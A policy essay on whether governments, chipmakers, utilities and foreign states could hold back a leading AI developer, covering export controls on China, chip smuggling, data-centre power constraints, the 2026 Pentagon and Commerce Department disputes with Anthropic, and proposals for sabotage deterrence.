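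Governments have been reluctant to switch off installed chips. In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued guidance on chips that foreign data centres might have obtained without the necessary licence. US rules might have justified switching these chips off, but Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the data centres could keep using and servicing them until further notice. The exemption covers "bona fide operators", a term the guidance does not define (Holland & Knight, 2026).

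Suppliers keep a stronger hold over chipmaking machines, because the machines need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines in Chinese fabs. Goujon and colleagues expect that the machines would then degrade and eventually fail, and that China might retaliate by withholding magnets, tungsten and other materials the toolmakers need.

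### Withholding chips from China

The best evidence on chip embargoes comes from the American controls on China, whose AI companies are among the most capable in the world. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and sales of advanced AI chips to all of China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market.

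The US government then loosened its controls on chip exports to China. It lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes. The chips must first be tested in the United States, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that they would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff on entry. Controls meant to limit China's capabilities had partly become a way to raise revenue. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

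The controls did coincide with a large gap in compute. About 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to China, including chips it made itself, while 72 percent went to the United States. American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese companies did in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. One of Huawei's data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7 percent of what SpaceX has at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

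The gap in model capability is much smaller. An early 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Goujon and colleagues find that Chinese companies narrowed this gap even as the gap in data centres widened. They credit better algorithms, evasion of the controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

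This doesn't show that the controls failed. Nobody knows where Chinese developers would be with unlimited chips, and the heads of several have named compute as a core constraint on competing at the frontier. A shortage also has effects that don't show up when comparing the best models. A company can put most of its chips into one training run and produce an excellent model, then have too few left to serve many customers or run large numbers of AI workers. For a government worried about a developer that wants to run millions of copies of an AI, the shortage's effect on running models may matter more than its effect on training them.

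### Smuggling and renting

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The central estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI compute in China. It is based on two methods. The first adds up chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then allows for undetected cases, which gives roughly 530,000. The second uses estimates of how many sellers operate in China's grey market and how much each sells, which gives roughly 700,000.

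Both estimates depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The range is so wide because the researchers assumed detection rates from 10 to 80 percent. Customs records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Some buyers have been open about their purchases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, lists direct acquisition by universities and research institutions among the likely routes.

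Smuggling was a big help to China, but it would do much less for a leading developer trying to keep up its growth. Nvidia will produce chips with the computing power of about 23 million H100s in 2026, so all the chips smugglers are thought to have moved in two years equal about ten days of its output. A developer that needed millions of chips would also have trouble hiding the purchases, the buildings and the electricity.

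Renting chips was easier still, and mostly legal. Chinese companies could use restricted chips in other countries over the internet, and some may have bought them through foreign subsidiaries without the required licences, as Quartz (2026) reported. A BIS rule from November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences to export the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments by renting in third countries.

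Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives November 19 as the date the rule took effect, although Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a delay of 90 days. Either way, the rule is too new to have measurable results. It does show how slowly a government can react to an obvious workaround. Four years passed between the first broad chip controls and the rule on renting, and in that time AI went from the first version of ChatGPT to systems that do much of the work of software engineers.

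### China's replacements

China has tried harder than anyone to build substitutes for the chips it can't buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. CEPA cites a lower figure of 600,000 for 2026, which is Huawei's target for only one model of chip.

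Memory is the main obstacle for Chinese AI chipmakers. Before the export controls of December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for one to two million AI chips. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will use memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. Another half will use slower memory, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year, about two years after the controls began. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

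As Chinese memory makers expand, the weakness of Chinese processors will become the larger obstacle, because SMIC can't buy EUV machines and probably won't exceed the transistor density of a 5-nanometre process this decade. Under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei might produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which would be at most 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

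These are forecasts, and China has beaten some pessimistic ones before. In conventional memory, it went from complete dependence on foreign suppliers in 2015 to shipping products two or three years behind the leaders. Sales by its top five toolmakers have been growing 36 percent a year, while the leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China have been shrinking. The Chinese government seems willing to accept slower progress now to build up its own suppliers. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China restricted imports of the chip.

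Chinese chips have had mixed results in practice. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on 50,000 Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, by techbuzzchina, examines that claim. A country can apparently train large models without Nvidia after several years of determined effort, though not in the quantities that American companies take for granted.

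A leading developer in the United States or Europe would be easier to cut off than China in some ways. It would have no SMIC to fall back on and no $47.5 billion state fund to build one. It would also have no domestic grey market like China's, where reselling restricted American chips is legal. Its managers would be subject to the laws of the government that wanted to stop it.

The controls on China, however, applied to companies that were already behind and could study the leader's models, train on their outputs and learn from its published ideas. A leader has nobody ahead of it to copy, so an embargo might set it back by more than seven months, unless its own AI could find the improvements that the Chinese companies borrowed.

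## Can control of electricity and building sites hold a developer back?

A developer that has its chips still needs somewhere to run them, and local utilities and officials control most of the electricity and land it could use. Before it builds, hundreds of them could offer it a site, so one refusal does little to hold it back. After it builds, it usually depends on one electricity supplier at a site it can't move.

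### What a large site needs

The AI data centre with the most power is New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity for its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. Cooling and other equipment add roughly 20 to 40 percent to these figures. About one in five such estimates is probably off by a factor of more than 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

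Land is rarely the hard part, according to Van de Graaf's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025). Developers look for places with cheap power, fast fibre-optic lines and plenty of water, since cooling can take millions of gallons a day. They need zoning and environmental permits, builders, transformers to lower the voltage for their equipment, and either a grid connection or their own generators. They also need batteries or other storage, because the power that AI servers draw can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second (International Energy Agency, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

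Few developers have gone to remote places to find electricity and building sites. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States. All but two are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, so most have many voters living nearby.

The electrical equipment often takes longer to get than the building takes to put up:

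| What the developer waits for | Typical wait in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grid connection in Virginia | 7 to 10 years |
| New American power plant, from grid request to operation | 5 years |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 5 years |
| Large transformer | 2 to 4 years |
| Construction of the data centre | Under 2 years |

The lower figure for Virginia is an average for a 100-megawatt connection in the north of the state, from Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*. The higher one comes from a Google executive quoted in Reuters' *Wait time to connect to the Virginia power grid* (2026). The five-year figure for power plants is the median for those that opened in 2025, from Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers.

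*Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy quotes a wait of about three years for turbines, while GE Vernova is scheduling deliveries for 2031. Three years may be optimistic, since a Siemens Energy sales executive said in April that the company was already filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (Argus, 2026).

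These waits have slowed the industry less than one might expect. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A leading developer needs only a few good sites, so it can look for spare power, order equipment early, or rent a site that is already connected. Anthropic, for example, uses SpaceX's Colossus 1. The queues also contain many projects that nobody will build. By April 2026, large users had asked to connect about 410 gigawatts to the Texas grid, enough for roughly 180 sites the size of Fairwater.

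The shortages still matter for the industry as a whole. The IEA expects data centres to use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, and expects AI-focused ones to triple their use. It thinks bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely.

### Who can refuse, and what happens next

Utilities and grid operators can refuse a connection, but they more often make a customer wait or offer a provisional connection they can interrupt when the grid is strained. Local councils control zoning and building permits, while states control many environmental permits and tax breaks. National bodies have also restricted data centres. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019 and now allows them only under strict efficiency rules. Ireland's grid operator froze new projects in 2022 unless they could generate their own power.

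By June 2026, 14 American states had considered a moratorium on data centres, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, which would have stopped data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She supported a pause but wanted an exemption for a project at a former mill in the town of Jay. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* reports that the state's chamber of commerce had asked for a veto. The developer in Jay could carry on after the veto, though Mills signed a separate law that bars data centres from claiming certain business incentives.

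New York went further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until officials finish a study of their effects. She expects the study to take about a year. But developers can continue under the old rules if their applications were complete before July 14 or if they need only local permits, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Other developers can wait, plan a site below 50 megawatts, or build in another state. A smaller site carries some risk, because the legislature has passed a bill with a 20-megawatt limit, which Hochul has not signed.

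Local pauses tend to be short. Memphis, where SpaceX has its Colossus sites, considered a one-year moratorium but settled on a shorter pause (Building Design+Construction, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026). Anne Arundel County in Maryland adopted a 15-month moratorium but let existing data centres expand (Gellman, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*, 2026). Charlotte, North Carolina, chose 150 days, and WSOC-TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports a warning that stopping projects already in the pipeline could put the city at serious legal risk.

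Exemptions like these favour companies that built early. If the leading developer already has sites it can enlarge, a moratorium may slow its rivals more than it slows the leader.

Authorities have also mostly asked data centres to cover their costs and reduce their strain on local water and power. Virginia has a tariff that makes large users pay 85 percent of transmission capacity costs while they build up their demand, according to the Belfer Center. ION Analytics reports that Oklahoma and Tennessee passed laws in May that make data centres pay the full cost of serving them, and that Arizona suspended tax credits for three years. The governor of Texas wants data centres to use less water and add to the state's power supply, but did not propose a moratorium, according to MultiState. These measures show that states can raise a developer's costs, but the officials involved were thinking about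 electricity bills, and none of the conditions concerns what a developer does with its models.

### Electricity compared with chips

Electricity for a site that a developer has yet to choose is a very different input from electricity for a site it already runs:

| Test | Advanced chips | Power for a new site | Power for a running site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | TSMC makes nearly all of them | Hundreds of utilities in many countries | Usually one utility |
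| Substitutes | Older or weaker chips | Gas turbines, batteries, renewables | Backup generators, for a limited time |
| Time to replace | More than three years for a new fab | Years in a crowded area, less where power is spare | As long as it takes to find another powered building |
| Moving elsewhere | Little help, since other designers use the same factories | Fairly easy | Slow and expensive |
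| First effect of a refusal | The developer stops growing | One project is late | The site stops |

Control of electricity is a poor check on new sites, mainly because a developer refused power by a utility in Ohio may build in Texas instead. To hold one firm back, utilities and governments in many places would have to refuse together, and each would have a reason to agree to supply the firm, because the first to do so would get the investment.

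A leading developer could also outbid almost anyone for electricity. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of power for a year costs about $700 million. Paying double would add only about 1 percent to the purchase and lease obligations Anthropic has due within a year.

Gas turbines come closest to being a chokepoint, because GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate the market. Their combined backlog is more than 200 gigawatts. But they could not easily single out one developer, because it could buy electricity from a utility that already owns turbines. GE Vernova also plans to raise its yearly output from 20 to 30 gigawatts by 2030, if orders hold up, and Mitsubishi aims to double its capacity from the 2024 level. Automated factories might expand much faster than that. China may have more leverage than any turbine maker, because some of the power electronics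 and transformers in data centres depend on materials from a few producers, many of them Chinese.

The federal government, meanwhile, is trying to speed things up. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, told six regional grid operators to either show that their rules for large users were adequate or propose better ones. A developer that meets resistance from a county or state may therefore have federal support.

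### Switching off a running site

The case for electricity as a check is strongest once the developer has built its data centres. A large data centre can't be moved or hidden, and it needs constant power. Cutting that power stops the installed chips at once, whereas a chip embargo leaves them running.

Suppose a developer has five equal sites, each served by a different utility. If one utility disconnects its site, the developer loses 20 percent of its computing power that day. If the developer's stock of chips had been growing 2.5-fold a year, a chip embargo would take about three months to leave it 20 percent short of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

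Cutting a site's power is also easier to target at one developer than most chip controls are. ASML can't slow one developer without slowing the others, but many of the largest AI sites mainly serve a single developer. Cutting power to New Carlisle would hurt Anthropic and Amazon but not OpenAI. At a site with many tenants, a power cut would also stop the work of companies that had done nothing wrong.

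Grid operators may soon have better tools for limiting how much grid power a developer uses. FERC has ordered PJM, which runs the largest American grid, to create new services for large users that share a site with a generator and agree to limit their draw from the grid. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) explains that these customers must install equipment that keeps their draw within the agreed limit, because FERC thought penalties alone might not be enough. A customer that breaks the rules twice loses the service, though it can still seek an ordinary connection. PJM proposed to start the services in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

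These rules exist to keep the grid stable. They give an operator the technical means to limit one data centre, but not the right to do so because it objects to a training run. A government would need separate legal authority for that, and the will to use it. Maine's governor gave up a moratorium she supported to protect one planned project, which suggests that a state would be very reluctant to close a working site that provides jobs and tax revenue. The utility would also lose a huge customer, for which it may have built new lines and power plants.

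The developer could move urgent work to its other sites. To stop it completely, the authorities responsible for all its sites would have to act within a short time of each other. A national government could perhaps arrange that within its own country.

### Generating power on site

A developer with its own power plant doesn't depend on a utility to keep its power on. On-site gas projects in the pipeline for American data centres total 47 gigawatts, according to Kauf, but much of this capacity may never be built. The IEA finds that only about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building, and expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centres by 2030. A newsletter post, *The IEA Weighs in*, puts all proposed on-site power at 70 gigawatts, with 5.6 gigawatts under construction.

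Reliable on-site power requires spare generators. The IEA calculates that a developer must build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its data centre needs, so a one-gigawatt site requires 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators. Because turbines are scarce, the agency doubts that on-site power is a faster route for large data centres. Some developers have turned to generators built around old airliner engines, but those are running short too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030*.

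Many on-site plants will keep a grid connection as a backup, but PJM's rules allow a power plant to leave the grid and serve only a data centre. The utility could then no longer cut off the developer's power. However, the developer would need a constant supply of gas from a pipeline that someone else could close, as well as spare parts and repairs from the turbine maker. The power plant would also be just as visible as the data centre. On-site generation therefore removes the utility's leverage but gives some to others, unless the developer can store a lot of fuel or run on solar panels and batteries.

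### Sites abroad

Building in several countries protects a developer from any one government, but it gives each government some control over the sites in its territory. The largest such project so far is a 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. It would have about twice as much power as the largest site under construction in the United States.

A Gulf government has a weak bargaining position before construction, because the developer can build in a neighbouring country or at home. War has weakened that position further. The IEA reports that data centres have been targets in conflict zones, and that the conflict in the Middle East could change where companies build.

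The host government's bargaining position improves once the buildings are full of chips. Oil and mining companies face the same problem, which economists call the obsolescing bargain. A country offers good terms to attract an investment, then asks for better terms for itself after the investor has spent the money. A Gulf government that controls both the permits and the electricity companies could also act without having to win over dozens of utilities, counties and states.

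When the United States considered letting the Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, it bargained in advance over where the chips would be, who would operate them and what obligations would come with them, according to CEPA. Each side could still hurt the other later. The host could cut the power within minutes, while the United States could stop new chips from arriving, though the shortage would take months to be felt. Cutting the power might also discourage developers from building there again, so the host would probably save the threat for something it wanted badly, such as a share of the computing power or access to the best models. It would have less reason to use the threat to make a developer more cautious.

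## Can governments make a leading AI developer comply?

The US government put heavy pressure on Anthropic twice in 2026. In February it demanded that the company drop two limits on what the military could do with its models, and Anthropic refused. In June it ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its best models, and Anthropic obeyed. Nobody withheld chips or cut off electricity in either case.

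### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction on military use and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security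 and the other treats it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the military and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal notice that Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower and barred its products from purchases for national security systems. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that Anthropic understood the notice to cover Claude only where customers used it as a direct part of a military contract.

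Anthropic could easily survive the narrow version of the ban. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, well under 1 percent of its revenue. But it rents most of its computing power from companies that also sell to the military, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Renting out a server is a commercial activity, so the broad ban would have forced each of them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The ban might also have applied to investments in Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes, and called the order "attempted corporate murder", according to Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026).

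Hegseth's post was a joint threat of the kind that Clayton and colleagues model. The Pentagon had little to withhold from Anthropic itself, so it tried to use its power over other companies to deprive Anthropic of things it couldn't do without.

### How the suppliers responded

Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon, and two other cloud companies, Google and Amazon, also kept it available outside defence work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, said it would follow the government's direction and look for other models. It expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single AI company. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the order meant for them.

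Lockheed had little to lose by leaving Anthropic, whereas the cloud companies owned shares in it and had enormous contracts with it. The law also favored the cloud companies, and the government later conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic. But the Pentagon could still have punished a disobedient supplier by quietly giving its next contract to another company, as Judge Rita Lin pointed out in her August ruling. A cloud company that earned more from the military and less from Anthropic might have complied.

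### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. The results conflict:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued |
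| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and struck down the first designation |
| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation, 2 to 1 |

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court in April weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran.

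Lin found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She saw no evidence that the company could alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it. The day after the designation became final, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

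The appeals court applied a broader law. Its majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the court thought the military could not be expected to use an old version forever.

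Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

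### Whether the pressure worked

Anthropic still has both limits, although it told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. This is decent evidence that a developer will accept a large financial loss over something it cares about, but much weaker evidence about physical dependence, because the suppliers never cut Anthropic off. Lin blocked the broad ban within a month, so nobody learned what Amazon or Google would have done under a lawful order.

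The pressure may have had more effect on other developers. Within hours of the February announcement, OpenAI announced a deal to take over the classified work. It said it had sought similar protections against surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it then had to amend the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In September the dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

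The military also depended on Anthropic. A senior official told reporters that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" from the company, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was part of Maven, a system that combines intelligence from many sensors for American troops. In April, while the designation was still in dispute, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. A government would find it even harder to give up a developer that was much further ahead.

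### The June licensing order

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. It reportedly did so because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, exposing their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed the letter.

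The letter covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Businesses in allied countries lost access without warning in the middle of their work, usually with no right to compensation. On June 26, a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable returned to international users with tighter safeguards on July 1, 19 days after the first letter.

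Lawyers had not expected the government to use export law this way. The United States had used it to stop chip shipments and had briefly planned to apply it to the files that make up a model, but had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. The government published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies.

Anthropic did change its conduct this time, withdrawing two products and then strengthening the safeguards on Fable. The government achieved this through legal authority alone, without needing to threaten the company's access to chips. Anthropic's suppliers played no part.

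### Why Anthropic obeyed in June but not in February

In February Anthropic was entitled to refuse a contract term, and the penalty for refusing was lost business. In June it faced a binding order under export law, and people who deliberately break export law can go to prison.

The June order also required something much closer to what Anthropic already wanted. Two days before the letter, Amodei had proposed mandatory testing of advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic said that dropping the two military limits would "contradict our deeply held values". So the June order shows that a government can quickly get a fairly willing company to comply with a short, limited order. A developer that expected to gain enormous power by disobeying might behave very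 differently.

Physical dependence would matter more if a developer ignored a legal order, because an order works only if somebody carries it out. Anthropic rents its computing, so if it had ignored officials, they could have asked Amazon or Google to lock it out. If a developer owned its data centres and generated its own electricity, officials would have fewer people to ask, and eventually little choice but to send the police. Physical leverage also needs legal backing. Hegseth's ban would have put Anthropic's computing at risk, but it had no legal basis, so the suppliers did not have to follow it.

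A more serious gap is that both disputes were about who could use finished models, and for what. Neither the February ban nor the June letter required Anthropic to stop training models, and the company could still use them in its own research, though its foreign employees were a partial exception until June 26. That exception suggests that a nationality rule could slow research at a company with many foreign scientists. A software intelligence explosion would take place inside the developer, perhaps before the developer released anything. An order that restricts only customers could even leave the developer with more chips for research.

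### Proposals for clearer powers

The Institute for Law & AI objects that officials have been using laws written for other purposes and giving the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to fix this soon. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent verifiers to monitor the most powerful models. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its deployment, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The bill would give the government a clearer right to do roughly what it did in June, but would involve a judge from the start.

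Amodei went further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These powers would reach the work that the 2026 orders did not cover. The wait of 60 to 90 days could matter a great deal in a software intelligence explosion. If AI made three years of progress in one year, Davidson's central estimate, the wait would equal six to nine months of progress at today's pace. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, so a wait that applied only to American companies might use up their whole lead. A government worried about China would be tempted to waive it when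 it was most needed.

### What other states could withhold

Outside the United States, governments have no legal authority over what an American developer does at home. They would have to rely on the inputs they control:

| State | What it could withhold | When the developer would feel it | What holds the state back |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cloud computing, chip designs, foreign goods made with American technology | Within the hour for cloud computing | It may want the developer to succeed |
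| Taiwan | Chip manufacturing and packaging | Within about five months | It needs American weapons and support against China |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Probably within months | American troops help defend it |
| Japan | Specialty chemicals for chipmaking | When factories use up their stocks | American troops help defend it, and buyers would look for substitutes |
| Netherlands | EUV machines and their servicing | Over years for new machines | It relies on NATO, and the machines contain American parts |
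| China | Rare earths, gallium and other metals | When manufacturers use up their stocks | It wants access to American chips and customers |

Germany could arguably join this list, because ASML can't build its machines without optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf.

The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* argues that countries gain more power by making something indispensable than by trying to make everything themselves. Its example is the Netherlands, where it says ASML's position amounts to a veto over one part of the industry. But a veto is worth much less if the country that holds it can't use it without serious harm to itself. Taiwan could do the most damage to an American developer in the shortest time, but it also has the most to lose from a dispute with the United States. The Dutch have restricted ASML's sales to China, largely under American pressure. No middle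 power is known to have withheld chip supplies from an American AI company.

### Could middle powers act together?

Utilities would have to act together to refuse a developer, but Taiwan alone could cut off its supply of the newest chips. Taiwan would need the Netherlands and South Korea only to share the burden of American retaliation, or to make retaliation too expensive for Washington to pursue.

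*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes small groups of countries that each control a different part of the supply chain. Liu thinks such coalitions could spread power evenly enough to deter bullying by a superpower. Japan's experience shows why a country might prefer not to act alone. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers.

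A bigger problem for these coalitions is that their leverage works slowly. Withholding chips or machines would take months or years to hurt an American developer, whereas foreign users lost access to Anthropic's models almost immediately when Washington restricted them in June. If the two sides started cutting each other off, European and Asian companies would suffer first, and their governments would face pressure to give in before the developer had lost much. This disadvantage will grow as their economies come to depend more on American models.

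Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access, pool their computing power, and keep open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as a reserve. These measures would help them hold out longer. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the reserve partly depends on China continuing to publish them. States sometimes pay heavily for this kind of independence. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though the United States was an ally and provided its GPS signal for free.

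Middle powers could probably coordinate over access to AI, because each would get something it could use. It would be harder for them to coordinate to make a developer more cautious, because they would have to agree on what counted as dangerous, find out what was happening inside an American company, and keep up the pressure while the US government offered each of them a separate deal. An arrangement made in advance, such as a treaty that tied chip supplies to inspections, would have a better chance of working than a threat made during a crisis.

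### Threatening to sabotage data centres

A state with no useful input to withhold could threaten to destroy what the developer already has. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known version of this idea, mutual assured AI malfunction. Rival states would watch each other's AI projects. If one seemed close to a dominant lead, the others would sabotage it, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this, so none would try to race ahead.

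The proposal has some strengths. Sabotage, like a power cut, would affect chips the developer had already installed, and a state could carry it out without the consent of TSMC, a cloud company or the developer's government.

Many people doubt that governments could prevent a dangerous lead in AI by threatening to attack the project. Nuclear deterrence relies on a fairly clear signal, since everybody would notice a nuclear attack. There is no equally clear signal of a dangerous lead in AI. Satellite images can show how many buildings a developer has, but not whether a better algorithm has made the same chips ten times as productive. A state might therefore wait too long for proof, or attack a harmless project out of fear.

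The damage might also be temporary. Suppose a developer's stock of chips was due to grow 2.5-fold over the next year, and an attack destroyed half of it. If deliveries continued on schedule, the developer would be back to its old total in about five months. Even if the attack destroyed every chip, recovery would take about nine months. Sabotage would work far better alongside an embargo, because the developer then couldn't replace the lost chips. Sabotage would also give developers a reason to spread their chips over many sites, put some underground and improve their defences. A leader's own AI might be very good at cyberdefence.

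The most serious objection to threatening attacks on AI facilities is that the threat could start a war. The United States would probably treat a missile strike on an AI facility in Indiana as an act of war, and a nuclear-armed rival would know that. Covert sabotage is less dangerous but easier to deny, so it is a poor warning to others. Few middle powers could credibly threaten either. The idea therefore seems more useful as an argument for talks between the United States and China than as a check to rely on.

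### When the government and the developer want the same thing

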